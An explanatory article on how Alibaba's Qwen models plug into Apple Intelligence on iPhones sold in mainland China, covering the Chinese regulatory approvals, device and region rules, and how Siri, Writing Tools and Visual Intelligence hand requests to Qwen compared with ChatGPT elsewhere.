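# How Alibaba's Qwen fits into Apple Intelligence in China

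## Apple Intelligence, Qwen and why China has its own version

Apple Intelligence is Apple's name for the generative AI features on its phones, tablets, computers and headset, which produce or rework text and images. Apple has promised a first version for mainland China in December 2026. In that version, three features can use Qwen, the AI model of the Chinese company Alibaba, as an optional service: Siri, Apple's voice assistant; Writing Tools, which rewrites, proofreads and summarizes text; and Visual Intelligence, which answers questions about what the camera or screen shows. According to Constantin's *Apple confirms its AI features reach China in December, with Qwen* (2026), which reports on Apple's announcement of 31 October, the rest of the release runs on Apple's own models, including features that translate phone calls or remove unwanted objects from photos. Users decide whether to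 switch Qwen on, according to Xinhua's *Alibaba's Qwen AI model to integrate into Apple Intelligence in landmark partnership* (2026).

Much of the press described a larger role for Qwen than Apple does. In July, 虎嗅网's *苹果AI用起来怎么样？* (2026), a hands-on review from a Chinese technology site, described Qwen as serving Apple's whole product range in China, and TechNode (2026), citing unnamed sources, expected it to supply the underlying AI. On the day of the announcement, Xinhua reported the view of Wang Xiaojie, an AI expert at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, that Apple was using a Chinese model as its "primary system-level AI backbone" in the country. Apple instead attributes Apple Intelligence to generative models that it built, and adds support for Qwen in "some" of the experiences, according to passages in *苹果智能11月4日起对国行iOS用户开放测试，12月正式推出* (2026) from 澎湃新闻, the Shanghai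 news outlet also known as The Paper. Apple's wording is the better guide because Apple decides which models its software calls. It is still a company's description of its own product, though, and the quoted passages do not name Apple's models.

### What Apple Intelligence is

Apple first showed Apple Intelligence in June 2024 and launched it in the United States later that year. The name covers many separate functions rather than one app or model. Some rewrite emails or summarize missed messages, and others edit photos or generate images. Siri also uses Apple Intelligence. In June 2026 Apple announced a new generation of these features together with Siri AI, a rebuilt assistant. Apple's press release *WWDC26* (2026) stated that neither would be available in China while the company worked through regulatory requirements. Chinese users are therefore mostly waiting for the older features, which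 were still to come on 2 December, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026).

Outside China, Apple Intelligence can handle a request in three places.

With on-device processing, a model stored on the phone runs on the phone's own chip, so the request does not leave the phone. One example Apple gives is ranking notifications by priority. The models have to fit in the phone's storage, where Apple Intelligence takes up to 8 GB on most supported iPhones and up to 14 GB on an iPhone 17 Pro or iPhone Air, according to Apple's support pages.

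Private Cloud Compute is Apple's server system for requests that need more computing power than the device has. Image Playground, Apple's image generator, sends users' descriptions of the pictures they want to these servers. Apple says the servers use the data only to fulfil the request and do not keep it, and that Apple cannot read it, though the company may record details such as the request's approximate size and how long it took. Independent experts may inspect the server software to check those protections, according to an explainer on the US military site soc.mil.

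An outside chatbot is one run by another company, and Apple's software consults it only if the user agrees. In most of the world this is ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI. Apple passes on the request and shows the reply, which OpenAI's model generates.

Qwen takes ChatGPT's place in China. MacRumors' *Apple Trained Own AI Model for China Market With Help From Alibaba* (2026) directly compares the two integrations, so the rules in Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy* suggest how Qwen's may work. The ChatGPT extension is off until the user turns it on. If the user then tells Siri to ask ChatGPT for a poem, the request goes straight to OpenAI. If the user doesn't mention ChatGPT but Apple's software determines that it might help, Siri asks before sending anything, though users can turn this confirmation off. In Writing Tools and Visual Intelligence, the user chooses separately for each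 feature whether to use ChatGPT. OpenAI receives the request, any attached photo or document, and details such as the time zone, language and type of device. Apple hides the user's IP address but shares a rough location.

What OpenAI may do with this material depends on whether the user has signed in. Apple states that without an account, OpenAI must not train its models on the material, and must not store it unless the law requires that. With an account, OpenAI's ordinary policies apply, and it may log the conversation and train on it. *苹果智能将登陆中国* (2026), published on the news portal 凤凰网 (ifeng), reports that users in China have to log in to a Qwen account or sign in through Apple, which leaves no obvious equivalent of ChatGPT's account-free mode. However, Alibaba told Xinhua that it would not train models on users' requests or the answers, an assurance Apple does not give signed-in ChatGPT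 users.

### Qwen and the company behind it

Alibaba made its name in online shopping. Qwen (千问) is its family of generative AI models, which create text and images and analyse documents and photos (Baptista, Reuters, August 2026). Alibaba's consumer chatbot is also called Qwen, so the name in a news report may mean a model, an app or the service behind an account. Chinese regulatory filings use a longer form, Tongyi Qianwen.

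Alibaba has published the weights of many Qwen models, including earlier flagships. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines without going through Alibaba. Alibaba did not publish the weights of Qwen4-Max, the new flagship it launched on 16 November 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Customers use that model through Alibaba's service or the Qwen app. It has 2.4 trillion parameters, can interpret images and can take in a million tokens at once (a token is a word or a piece of one). It costs $1.50 per million input tokens. Alibaba says that Qwen4-Max performs better than its predecessor while using fewer tokens, and that the average cost of completing a task has fallen by 60%, according to *阿里正式发布Qwen4*, a news item from the Chinese business and technology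 outlet 钛媒体.

At the launch, Alibaba said it would open the new generation's small and medium-sized models, and on 4 December it published the weights of one, Qwen4-35B-A3B. The model accepts images as well as text, and Alibaba intends it for coding and for people who want to run a model locally (TechNode, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context*, 2026). *Welcome Qwen 4* (merve and Yakefu, 2026), published the same day on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, described the new generation as cutting-edge intelligence for devices.

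Nothing in the announcements indicates that this is the Qwen used on Chinese iPhones. The Apple text quoted by 澎湃新闻 mentions Qwen without giving a version. In July, Counterpoint Research's *With China in Apple's AI Cart, Competition Set to Heat Up* (2026) suggested that Apple might get a customized model but saw "no clarity at this point". An open-weight Qwen could in principle run on hardware that Apple controls, but the need to sign in to a Qwen account suggests that Alibaba runs the service. Alibaba could then change the model without users installing anything.

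### Why ChatGPT and Google's models cannot do the same job

ChatGPT is banned in China, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence could be about to launch in China*, and Apple offers the ChatGPT extension only in regions where OpenAI's app and service are available. Generative AI services must also register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before they can operate in the country. According to Techlicious, Apple lacked this registration, which is why Apple Intelligence never launched for Chinese customers while it spread elsewhere. Apple obtained its registration in July 2026.

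Outside China, Apple uses Google's models differently from ChatGPT. It licensed the technology of Gemini, Google's model family, to build AFM 3 Cloud Pro, one of its Apple Foundation Models. That model runs in Private Cloud Compute, so the requests it handles stay on Apple's servers, and users do not choose Google as they choose ChatGPT. Counterpoint Research doubted that Apple could offer this model in China, where user data would probably have to stay with a local cloud company, though it added that the exact hosting requirements were unclear. Other Apple models may face the same difficulty, since 虎嗅网 reports that Apple has acknowledged developing the third generation of its models with Google. Apple has postponed the hardest part of the problem by leaving Siri AI, the assistant that relies on that generation, out of the first Chinese release.

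Reports disagree about what Chinese law requires. 9to5Mac wrote in August 2026 that China permits only Chinese AI models. BGR's *Apple Intelligence Will Launch In China With Alibaba's New AI Model*, drawing on a February 2025 Bloomberg report, said the government required Apple to use local models, but only on devices bought in China. But Reuters reported in August 2026 that Apple had trained its own large language model for the Chinese market with Alibaba's help. According to MacRumors' summary, this made Apple the first foreign company with the Chinese government's approval to offer a proprietary AI model.

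If Reuters is right, the flat rule that 9to5Mac described is wrong, and a foreign developer can get a model approved, at least if it made the model for China with a Chinese company's help. The July list is weaker evidence for this. *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (Caixin, 2026) reports that the list also included Galaxy AI, the service of the South Korean manufacturer Samsung, but a foreign-branded service does not necessarily use a foreign model. None of this gives ChatGPT a way into China, but it does suggest that in practice Apple needed a local partner and the regulator's consent, rather than a Chinese model in every feature.

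### How Apple came to choose Alibaba

Apple had commercial reasons to want a partner quickly. China is its second-largest iPhone market, and the research firm Canalys estimates that Apple's shipments there fell 17% in 2024, losing it first place to the Chinese manufacturer Vivo. MacRumors' *Apple Partners With Alibaba to Bring iPhone AI Features to China* cites that figure and outlines Apple's search for a partner, with much of the account coming from the technology news site The Information. In 2024 Apple first considered Baidu, the Chinese search company, as its main AI partner, but found that Baidu's models did not meet its requirements. It also passed over DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that had just drawn worldwide attention by developing a model at much lower cost than its rivals. AppleInsider reports that Apple also considered ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. These are press accounts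 of private talks, and Apple did not publish its reasons. According to TechNode's sources, Baidu was nonetheless building an AI search function for the Chinese version in July 2026.

Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed the deal in February 2025. He told the World Government Summit in Dubai that Apple had talked to several Chinese companies and that "in the end they chose to do business with us". He added, "They want to use our AI to power their phones." The Information reported that the two companies had by then submitted material to the Chinese authorities for approval. Alibaba's shares had risen by as much as 8.6% on the first report of the deal.

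In June 2025 Alibaba released versions of its Qwen3 models for MLX, Apple's software framework for running AI models on its own chips. AppleInsider, 9to5Mac and BGR took the release as a sign that Apple Intelligence would soon launch in China. It was weak evidence, because an MLX version makes it easier for developers to run Qwen on Apple hardware, which is useful whether or not Apple builds Qwen into anything. Developers in China did not get a test version of Apple Intelligence until November 2026, about 17 months later.

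Apple named Qwen in a Chinese-language guide for Mac users in August 2026, Baptista reported. It formally confirmed the partnership on 31 October, according to *牵手阿里千问，苹果智能即将登陆中国市场* (王, 2026), a report for a Chinese business daily. This was more than 20 months after Tsai's remarks, and the arrangement had changed somewhat from the one they suggested. Reuters described the model that Apple trained for China as a break with its earlier plan to rely on domestic models, and as one half of a "dual-track strategy", in MacRumors' summary. On that account, Alibaba provides the Qwen service, which users can switch on or leave off, and also helped Apple with its own model, a contribution that no setting on the phone would remove.

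## What was approved, when it arrives and who can use it

The Cyberspace Administration of China registered Apple Intelligence in July 2026. On 29 September, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which licenses phones for Chinese networks, renewed its permits for several iPhones and added AI models to those permits. Apple gave developers a test version on 4 November and promised a public version in December. As of 4 December, Apple had not released it.

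MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Finally Cleared to Launch in China* (2026) covered the registration, China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026) covered a remark by Apple's Tim Cook in October, and AppleInsider's *Apple Intelligence arrives in China via iOS 27.3 developer beta* (2026) covered the test version. None of these events gave ordinary iPhone owners anything they could use.

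### Registration of the service

The main Chinese regulation on generative AI is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023. It applies to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to research or a company's internal use. Under Article 17, providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms under an earlier regulation on recommendation algorithms. That regulation lets a provider file up to ten working days after its service starts, but in practice the authorities require generative AI services to be registered before launch.

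Apple accidentally offered the features without a registration once, in March 2026. The Chinese news site City News Service reported that the "Siri" entry became "Apple Intelligence and Siri" on some phones running iOS 26.4, from the iPhone 15 Pro onwards. Owners could use writing tools, edit photos and create their own emoji, according to eWeek's *Apple Intelligence Just Leaked in China (It Wasn’t Supposed to)*. The entry soon disappeared, and people who had already downloaded the model lost access. 9to5Mac, which had reported an apparent launch, corrected its story.

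Apple blamed a software glitch for the service's accidental appearance in March. It said it had not formally launched the service in mainland China and that a launch depended on regulatory approval. Mark Gurman, who covers Apple for Bloomberg, wrote that the service had been "ready to go for months" but that Apple did not yet have that approval. His claim that it was ready is believable because the features evidently ran on ordinary Chinese phones, but the March version was not necessarily the one Apple later registered.

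On 15 July the Cyberspace Administration published a list of seven on-device generative AI services for smartphones, including Apple Intelligence. 快科技's *苹果中文AI终于要落地了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, reports that the company behind the registration is Apple Technology Development (Shanghai) and that the entry covers iPhones made for the mainland Chinese market. The regulator had completed the registration on 8 July, according to 新机情报社, a self-published account on the Chinese portal Sina. This source is weak, because the same post wrongly predicted that the features would come with iOS 27 in September.

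The registration covers an on-device service for iPhones, not iPads or Macs. Alibaba has a separate registration for Qwen. An Apple company holds the on-device registration, so Apple rather than Alibaba is presumably accountable to the regulator for this part of the system. The registration did not come with a release date, and ChannelNews' *Apple AI Tools Cleared For China Launch With Alibaba And Baidu* noted that Apple had not confirmed when the service would become available.

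### Permits for the phones

Nothing changed on users' phones for the rest of the summer. Apple released iOS 27 to the public on 15 September, with new Apple Intelligence features for other countries. Chinese iPhones got the update without those features, and Apple's release notes for mainland China did not mention Apple Intelligence, according to 快科技's *苹果iOS 27正式版推送* (2026).

The next official step concerned the phones. Under the Telecommunications Regulations, which China's State Council first issued in 2000, a phone that connects to the public network must meet national standards and have a network access permit. The manufacturer applies to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology with evidence, such as a lab test report, that the phone meets the standards. Nobody may sell the phone in China or connect it to the network without a permit. These rules treat a phone as network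 equipment, and the permit requirement does not mention AI models.

AI models nevertheless appeared in the permits. In October 快科技 reported that internet users had found new entries in the ministry's records for several iPhones. One was the iPhone Duo, Apple's folding phone, which had received a trial permit on 2 September. The ministry replaced that permit on 29 September and renewed those of other models the same day, including the iPhone 15 Pro, 16 Pro, Air, 17 and 18 Pro Max. The new permits contained three registration numbers, one each for Apple Intelligence, Qwen and Tongyi Wanxiang, Alibaba's model for generating images.

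The *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, described the permits as permission to add the two Alibaba models to the phones. ChinaTechNews' *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026), which republishes a MacRumors article, cites that report and adds that the July registration was only an initial clearance and that Apple needed another before it could offer the features to consumers. It is unclear whether the ministry examined the models. It entered numbers from the AI registration system in the permits, so it may simply have recorded approvals that Apple and Alibaba already held.

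The numbers may also indicate how long Apple had been waiting. Each begins with eight digits that look like a date: 1 September 2023 for Qwen, 9 October 2024 for Tongyi Wanxiang and 16 June 2025 for Apple Intelligence. Qwen's date is plausible because 快科技 describes Qwen as one of the first large models to complete registration in China. If the digits in Apple's number are also a date, the authorities assigned the number about nine months before the March accident and more than a year before Apple's service appeared on the July 2026 list. This is an inference from the format, but it would fit Gurman's statement that only approval was missing.

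快科技 speculated that Chinese models might take over text polishing, summaries, image generation and photo search, leaving Apple's small models with privacy-sensitive tasks. Two weeks later, Apple announced a smaller role for Qwen. 极果's *国行Apple智能来了* (2026), from a Chinese consumer technology site, concluded more cautiously from the separate permit numbers that Apple's and Alibaba's models exist side by side, at least for regulatory purposes. The permits do not show which model handles a particular request.

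### The announcement, the beta and the public release

On 14 October Bloomberg reported that Apple would bring its first AI features to China in December, with iOS 27.3. Cook, now Apple's executive chairman, was in Shanghai the next day. China Daily's headline presented his message as approval for Apple Intelligence. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, which spoke to Cook during the visit, reported a more limited approval, to offer a first set of core features (*刚刚，国行 Apple 智能官宣，但满血 SiriAI 还得等*, 2026). That matches Apple's support page, where the company promises China a "core set" of features.

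Apple published the timetable on 31 October, when it was still 30 October in California. The time difference is also why some American reports date the beta to 3 November instead of 4 November.

From 4 November, developers in China with a supported iPhone could install the developer beta of iOS 27.3 and switch the features on, according to 凤凰网科技's *iOS 27.3测试版上线* (2026). A developer beta is an unfinished version of the system that Apple distributes so developers can test their apps. Citing MacRumors, 凤凰网科技 expected a public beta, a test version for ordinary users, to follow soon. 极果 advised readers to keep test versions off their main phone and wait for the final release.

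Apple sent developers the third beta of iOS 27.3 on 1 December, two weeks after the second, according to 快科技's *苹果iOS 27.3 Beta 3发布* (2026). 快科技 still expected the final version that month, as did MacDailyNews a day later, but neither gave an exact date.

Many people who install iOS 27.3 will not get Apple Intelligence, because iOS 27 runs on phones that don't support it, including some as old as the iPhone 11 and the second-generation iPhone SE. The update also contains changes unrelated to AI, such as vertical tabs in Safari.

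### Supported devices and languages

The features work on the iPhone 15 Pro and 15 Pro Max, the iPhone 16 and later models, the iPhone Air and the iPhone Duo. MacDailyNews describes these as any iPhone with an A17 Pro chip or newer. The cut-off is the same as in other countries, and 爱范儿 attributes it to the limited memory of earlier phones. Apple states that supported devices bought before the launch will be able to activate the features.

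Users must also set both the phone and Siri to English or Simplified Chinese, according to China Daily's *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (2026). The same condition applies to live translation through AirPods, as 极果 found in a footnote to the announcement. Worldwide, Apple Intelligence supports 16 languages, including Traditional Chinese, the written form used in Hong Kong and Taiwan. The Chinese release would therefore not work on a phone set to Traditional Chinese, Japanese or French, even if the hardware qualified.

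The December release covers the iPhone but not the iPad, Mac or Vision Pro headset. Apple said other platforms will have to wait until it has the necessary approvals, and 爱范儿 reports that it gave no date for them.

On 15 July, the day the registration became public, Alibaba said that Apple Intelligence in China would incorporate Qwen across iOS, iPadOS, macOS and visionOS, the operating systems of all four products. Apple's narrower plan does not contradict this, because Alibaba listed the systems that would eventually include Qwen, while Apple set out what it would release in December. Bloomberg had expected the first release to cover the iPhone, iPad and Mac, according to 极果. By 31 October, Alibaba's own description of availability, as Xinhua reported it, mentioned only iOS.

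Apple has evidently prepared for the Mac as well, since its Chinese guide for Mac users named Qwen in August. The most likely reason for the delay is that the July registration covers only iPhones. It is unclear which further approvals Apple needs, and they may differ by product, since a Mac, for instance, does not connect to the mobile network as a phone does. Alibaba's list also left out watchOS, the Apple Watch's operating system. Elsewhere, a recent Apple Watch can use some Apple Intelligence features when paired with a supported iPhone.

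### Which version a phone will get

From December, Apple will offer a mainland Chinese version of Apple Intelligence with Qwen, alongside the international version with ChatGPT. How Apple decides which version a user gets matters for travellers and owners of imported phones.

According to Xinhua's report of Alibaba's announcement, the Qwen features will be available to people who bought a supported iPhone in China, and to people whose device location and Apple Account region are both China. The account region is the country a user has chosen for their Apple Account, and it doesn't change when they travel. 爱范儿 describes the same rule for the whole mainland version of Apple Intelligence, not just Qwen, and adds a third case, a phone in mainland China with no Apple Account signed in.

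As of 7 November, Apple's support page used almost the same criteria to identify devices on which Apple Intelligence did not work at all. These were devices bought in mainland China, and devices bought elsewhere if the user was in mainland China with a mainland account. The December release therefore appears to give the mainland version to the phones that Apple has so far excluded and leave the others unchanged. The page did not yet describe the new arrangement, so several practical questions remain open.

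**A Chinese iPhone taken abroad** keeps the mainland version, according to 爱范儿 and MacDailyNews. Buying the phone in mainland China is enough for the rule to apply, so changing location or account region should make no difference. MacDailyNews says these phones have model numbers ending in CH/A.

Apple's earlier block worked in the same way. In 2025 a reader of 9to5Mac bought an iPhone on a visit to China, left the country and still could not find Apple Intelligence in the settings. *Apple Intelligence on Devices Purchased in China, Used Abroad* (2025), a thread on Apple's user forum, describes a MacBook bought in mainland China that still lacked Apple Intelligence after its owner moved to Singapore and changed the region of both the computer and the account. The top-ranked reply called it a hardware restriction. If the hardware does determine the version, a person who buys a mainland iPhone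 second-hand in Singapore will also get the mainland version of Apple Intelligence.

Apple's page doesn't make clear whether owners who already live abroad can switch on the features there. Apple says existing devices will be able to activate them "in that region", meaning mainland China. This could mean that the owner has to be there to switch them on, or it could just describe where the launch takes place. It is also unclear whether Qwen will answer requests sent from other countries.

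**A US iPhone with a US account in Shanghai** should keep the international version, because neither the phone nor the account is from mainland China. Apple also states that Apple Intelligence continues to work when users travel to other regions. In *iPhone 的 Apple 账户从中区切换至美区可以使用Apple Intelligence吗*, a thread on Apple's Chinese-language forum, a user reported using it in mainland China on a MacBook bought elsewhere, with a foreign account. This is consistent with Apple's rule, but it is one person's experience with a computer, from before the Chinese release.

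The visitor would probably have no outside chatbot, however, because the Qwen integration belongs to the mainland version and the ChatGPT extension is not available in China. Signing out of the Apple Account could change this, since 爱范儿 reports that a phone in mainland China without an account gets the mainland version. Apple's page does not cover that situation.

**A US iPhone with a Chinese account in Shanghai** should get the mainland version, because both the location and the account region are Chinese. But in February 2025 Bloomberg reported, according to BGR's summary, that people who had bought their devices overseas would keep the original version of Apple Intelligence. The rule that Xinhua and 爱范儿 reported in October 2026 is the better guide because it is more recent and more specific.

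Some doubt remains about this case. 极果 observed that Apple's announcement did not address devices bought abroad. The July registration covers iPhones made for the mainland market, not US models. Apple may have an understanding with the regulator about imported phones, but none is public.

Which version the phone uses after its owner flies back to the United States is also uncertain. If the mainland version requires the phone to be in China, the phone should switch to the international version when it leaves. But 爱范儿 reports that users with the mainland version keep it when they leave the country, and doesn't limit this to phones bought there, whereas MacDailyNews mentions the lock only for CH/A models. Changing the account region to the United States should restore the international version on an imported phone, but would not on a Chinese one.

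The reports also differ on location. Xinhua refers to a device location "set to" China, which could mean an option in the phone's settings, while Apple and 爱范儿 refer to where the user actually is. Apple's wording should take precedence, but its page does not explain how the phone determines the user's location.

**A Hong Kong iPhone** counts as a foreign phone. Xinhua refers only to "China", but Apple's page consistently uses the term "China mainland", which excludes Hong Kong. The phone should therefore have the international version when used in Hong Kong. If its owner takes it across the border to Shenzhen, it keeps the international version with a Hong Kong account but should get the mainland version with a mainland account.

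For someone who commutes across that border with a mainland account, the rule, taken literally, would switch the phone between versions twice a day. If 爱范儿 is right that the mainland version persists, the phone would keep that version even at home in Hong Kong. The mainland version does not support Traditional Chinese, so a phone set to that language might have Apple Intelligence in Hong Kong but lose it in Shenzhen until the owner changed the language.

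## The features that call Qwen

An iPhone owner in China can reach Qwen by asking Siri, choosing "Compose with Qwen" in Writing Tools, or choosing "Ask Qwen" in Visual Intelligence. China Daily uses these names in its report on Apple's 31 October announcement. The user picks Qwen by name in Writing Tools and Visual Intelligence. The permission request matters most in Siri, because the user may simply have asked a question before Apple's software proposes Qwen.

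### Siri

Siri still handles simple requests itself, such as setting an alarm, changing a setting or answering an easy everyday question. It also handles changes made partway through a request better than before. In 爱范儿's *连夜实测 iPhone 国行 AI，亮点和槽点都在这了* (2026), an overnight test of the first beta, the tester asked for a 7 a.m. alarm, changed it to 8:30 and added a label, all in one sentence, and Siri understood the final request.

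Siri offers to pass a question to Qwen when it determines that Qwen is better suited to answer, according to 爱范儿's report on the announcement. The published accounts don't set out the criteria, but their examples fall into two groups. Some questions need information the phone doesn't have, such as the price of a flight from Guangzhou to Shanghai, which the overnight tester asked about. Others require a longer piece of writing. In 爱范儿's *实测 iPhone 国行 AI* (2026), a second test of the same beta, the tester requested a plan for a four-day trip to Jiuzhaigou, a scenic valley in Sichuan province, and Siri offered to use Qwen.

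Qwen does not fix all of Siri's shortcomings. The second tester found that Siri still failed when a sentence contained two tasks or required more complicated control of the phone. Apple and Alibaba say Qwen understands text and images and generates content, but neither has said that it can operate the phone. Turning Qwen on is therefore unlikely to help someone who wants Siri to change two settings at once.

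Nothing goes to Alibaba without the user's agreement, but 爱范儿 found that if the user declines Siri's offer to use Qwen for a harder question, Siri gives no answer. The older Siri, according to the same tester, at least returned a few web links when a question was too hard for it.

Users can also select a photo, a PDF or a presentation and ask Siri about it. Apple told users to expect a permission request before a "question, document or image" goes to Qwen, in China Daily's wording. The accounts of the feature don't include a file size limit or specify whether Siri sends the whole document or only the part on the screen when, for example, a user asks about one clause of a long contract.

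Qwen's answer appears inside Siri, so the user does not have to open another app. 爱范儿's *iPhone 国行 AI 真的来了，千问成为 Siri 新搭档* (2026) gives the example of a three-day itinerary for Kunming. A link next to the answer opens the Qwen app, where the user can continue. According to *一文看清楚：iPhone 国行 AI主要有哪些功能* (2026), from the Chinese technology site DoNews, the app connects to other services, including Alibaba's shopping site Taobao, the courier SF Express and the transport company Hello, and can take over requests to buy something, send a parcel or arrange a journey. Siri can show Qwen's advice on a trip, but by DoNews's account the booking would happen in the Qwen app. The link can also bring Siri users to Alibaba's shopping business.

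In the Chinese version, Siri has no lasting chat window, and a conversation disappears once the user dismisses it, according to 爱范儿's *iPhone Siri AI体验* (2026). The overnight tester found that Siri could follow the context of a continuous conversation. Both can be true if Siri keeps the context only until the user closes it. Abroad, Siri AI comes with an app that stores past conversations. The Chinese release does not include that app, according to 凤凰网科技's *iOS 27.3测试版上线，国行iPhone可体验苹果智能* (2026), which cites MacRumors.

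### Writing Tools

Writing Tools is available wherever the user can enter text. The second tester opened it in Apple's Notes and in other companies' apps, including the messaging app WeChat and the workplace apps Feishu and DingTalk. Its menu contains both Apple's functions and Qwen's.

Apple's own models rewrite, proofread and summarize text. They can also make it friendlier, more formal or more concise, or turn it into a list or table. "Compose with Qwen" produces new text or images from an instruction in ordinary language.

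Apple's and Qwen's roles overlap in practice, although the division is usually described as Apple editing and Qwen creating. The overnight tester asked "Compose with Qwen" to turn a blunt complaint to a manager into a tactful report. The complaint said that the month's targets were impossible and demanded more staff or less work, and the report had to keep those demands. 爱范儿 describes another use, turning a personal introduction into a classical Chinese poem of eight five-character lines. Both tasks begin with something the user has already written. Qwen lets the user ask for any change, while Apple's rewriting function offers a few set styles.

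Choosing between Apple's preset options and Qwen affects privacy as well as style. A person who wants to soften a message to their boss can tap Apple's "friendly" option or describe the tone they want to Qwen. The results may look similar, but the message goes to Alibaba only if the person uses Qwen.

Outside China, Apple has offered a text field in which users describe the change they want, such as making a passage read like a poem. Apple's *iOS 18 全新功能特色* (2024), a Chinese-language feature list for an earlier system, presents this field separately from the function that calls ChatGPT. The accounts of the Chinese beta don't mention the field. If Apple has left it out, users in China need Qwen for any change that the set styles don't cover.

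### Visual Intelligence

Users open Visual Intelligence by holding down the camera button, or from the Action button or Control Center. In the beta, the overnight tester found the choices "Ask", "Translate" and "Search" at the bottom of the camera view.

"Ask" sends the picture and the user's question to Qwen. The overnight tester pointed the phone at an English menu and asked which dishes would suit someone who doesn't eat seafood. The second tester suggests photographing a skincare product to ask about its main ingredients and what it is for. The examples in Apple's announcement are objects and places the user wants to know more about.

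"Search" looks for similar pictures and by default uses Baidu, not Qwen. "Translate" converts foreign text in the camera view, such as a road sign, but the testers do not identify the model behind it. A person could use Qwen, Baidu or an unidentified translation model, depending on which of the menu's three adjacent buttons they tap.

### Switching Qwen on and signing in

Users who enable the Qwen integration also choose what information to share, according to Xinhua. They do not necessarily have to set it up in advance, because a first difficult question can lead to the set-up. When the second tester asked for the Jiuzhaigou plan, the message requesting permission also said that a Qwen account was necessary.

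It isn't clear how often the permission request appears. Apple says users will see one before anything goes to Qwen, which suggests that it appears every time. But users of the ChatGPT extension can turn off Siri's permission requests, and Apple may allow the same for Qwen. In Writing Tools and Visual Intelligence, users call Qwen by choosing a button. The testers do not mention a permission request after that, and Apple may treat the choice as permission.

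Users can sign in with either a Qwen account or an Apple Account. With a Qwen account, they can later see their requests in the Qwen app, 爱范儿 reports. This makes up for Siri's lack of a history, but the history is in Alibaba's app, not Apple's. With an Apple Account, users can turn on Apple's Hide My Email, which gives Alibaba a substitute address instead of their real one. This doesn't make their requests anonymous, because a question or document can identify the person who sent it.

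Signing in through Apple may be a late addition. In an August guide, Apple told Mac users to sign in to their own Qwen account, according to MacRumors' *Apple Briefly Posts China Guide for Connecting Siri to Qwen AI* (2026). The guide covered using Qwen with Siri and Writing Tools, which required macOS 26.6 or later. Apple withdrew the guide less than a day after publishing it, so it is weak evidence for how the finished iPhone version will work. The October announcement is newer and concerns the iPhone directly.

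### Which Qwen model answers

Apple and Alibaba have not said which version of Qwen answers requests. 爱范儿, citing unnamed sources, reports that the service uses several Qwen models and will replace them as Alibaba develops new ones. Its other report on the announcement adds that the choice of model depends on the task. That is plausible, because a question about a photo needs a model that can interpret images, while a request for a poem does not.

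If this is right, two people who use "Qwen" on the same day may get answers from different models. The reports do not identify the models or explain how the system chooses between them.

The images that "Compose with Qwen" produces may come from Tongyi Wanxiang, the other Alibaba model named in the iPhones' network access permits. The permits presumably list Tongyi Wanxiang because the phones use it, and "Compose with Qwen" is the only announced function in which an Alibaba model makes pictures. But some Qwen models can also create images, and the companies have not disclosed which model generates the images for this function.

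### Three requests from start to finish

The first example is the overnight tester's question about the airfare. The tester did not describe every screen, so the permission step below comes from Apple's announcement and the second test.

1. The user asks Siri what a flight from Guangzhou to Shanghai costs. They can speak, or double-tap the bottom of the screen and type.
2. Siri determines that the question would suit Qwen and asks for permission to send it. A user who has not yet signed in must do so.
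3. The user agrees and the question goes to Alibaba. **Qwen enters here.**
4. Siri shows Qwen's answer, with a link to the Qwen app.

If Siri can answer a simple question, the process ends at the first step and Siri does not send the question to Qwen. If the user declines at the second step, Siri does not send the question either, and the user gets no answer.

To summarize a PDF, a user can select the text and tap "Summarize" in Writing Tools, if the app displaying the PDF allows it. Apple's model then writes the summary without Qwen. The user can instead select the file and ask Siri to summarize it. According to Apple, Siri then asks permission to send the document, and **Qwen handles the request if the user agrees**. The user can also ask Siri a more specific question, such as one about the deposit in a rental contract, whereas "Summarize" only condenses the text. 爱范儿's two tests do not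 include a PDF, so this example relies on Apple's account.

To have Qwen write a poem in Notes, the user opens a note, brings up Writing Tools, chooses "Compose with Qwen" and describes the poem, perhaps as eight lines about autumn for a retiring colleague. Qwen writes the poem after the user submits the description. Siri makes no decision in this process. If the user then selects the text and taps "Proofread", Apple's model checks it without involving Qwen. A poem that the user wrote without help would reach Qwen only if they asked Qwen to change it.

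### How the design compares with ChatGPT

Apple built the ChatGPT link first, releasing it with iOS 18.2 in December 2024 (Apple press release, 2024). Siri could pass ChatGPT the questions it could not answer, and Writing Tools, which could not write new text itself, got a "compose" option that called ChatGPT (Xinhua, *Apple announces Intelligence operating systems with new features*, 2024).

For China, Apple evidently kept its design and changed the supplier from OpenAI to Alibaba. Qwen fills the same gaps as ChatGPT, through nearly identical controls. OpenAI's *Apple Intelligence - Writing Tools FAQ* tells users to open Writing Tools, tap "Compose" and describe what they want in a field called "Compose with ChatGPT". According to Apple's 2024 feature list, ChatGPT can add images to the text, as Qwen can. OpenAI promises access to ChatGPT "without needing to jump between tools", and TechNode's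 *Alibaba's Qwen to be integrated into Apple Intelligence* (2026) reported in July that people would reach Qwen without switching apps.

The remaining differences are mostly in what surrounds the chatbot.

| | Qwen in mainland China | ChatGPT elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Qwen account, or sign-in through Apple | Optional |
| Siri's permission request | Appears before Siri sends anything; unclear whether users can turn it off | Users can turn it off |
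| Apple's assistant | Older Siri, without a lasting chat window | Siri AI in iOS 27, with an app that keeps past conversations |
| Blocking the chatbot completely | No published instructions | Apple's iPhone guide covers it |

The account requirement is the most important difference for privacy. In China, people cannot use Qwen through Apple's software without signing in.

Blocking matters mainly to people who manage a phone for someone else, such as parents. MacDailyNews' *How to use Apple Intelligence and ChatGPT with Siri on iPhone* (2024) reproduces Apple's 2024 instructions, which refer readers to a way to block all requests to ChatGPT. Apple could easily provide the same for Qwen, and instructions may be missing only because the Chinese version is still in testing.

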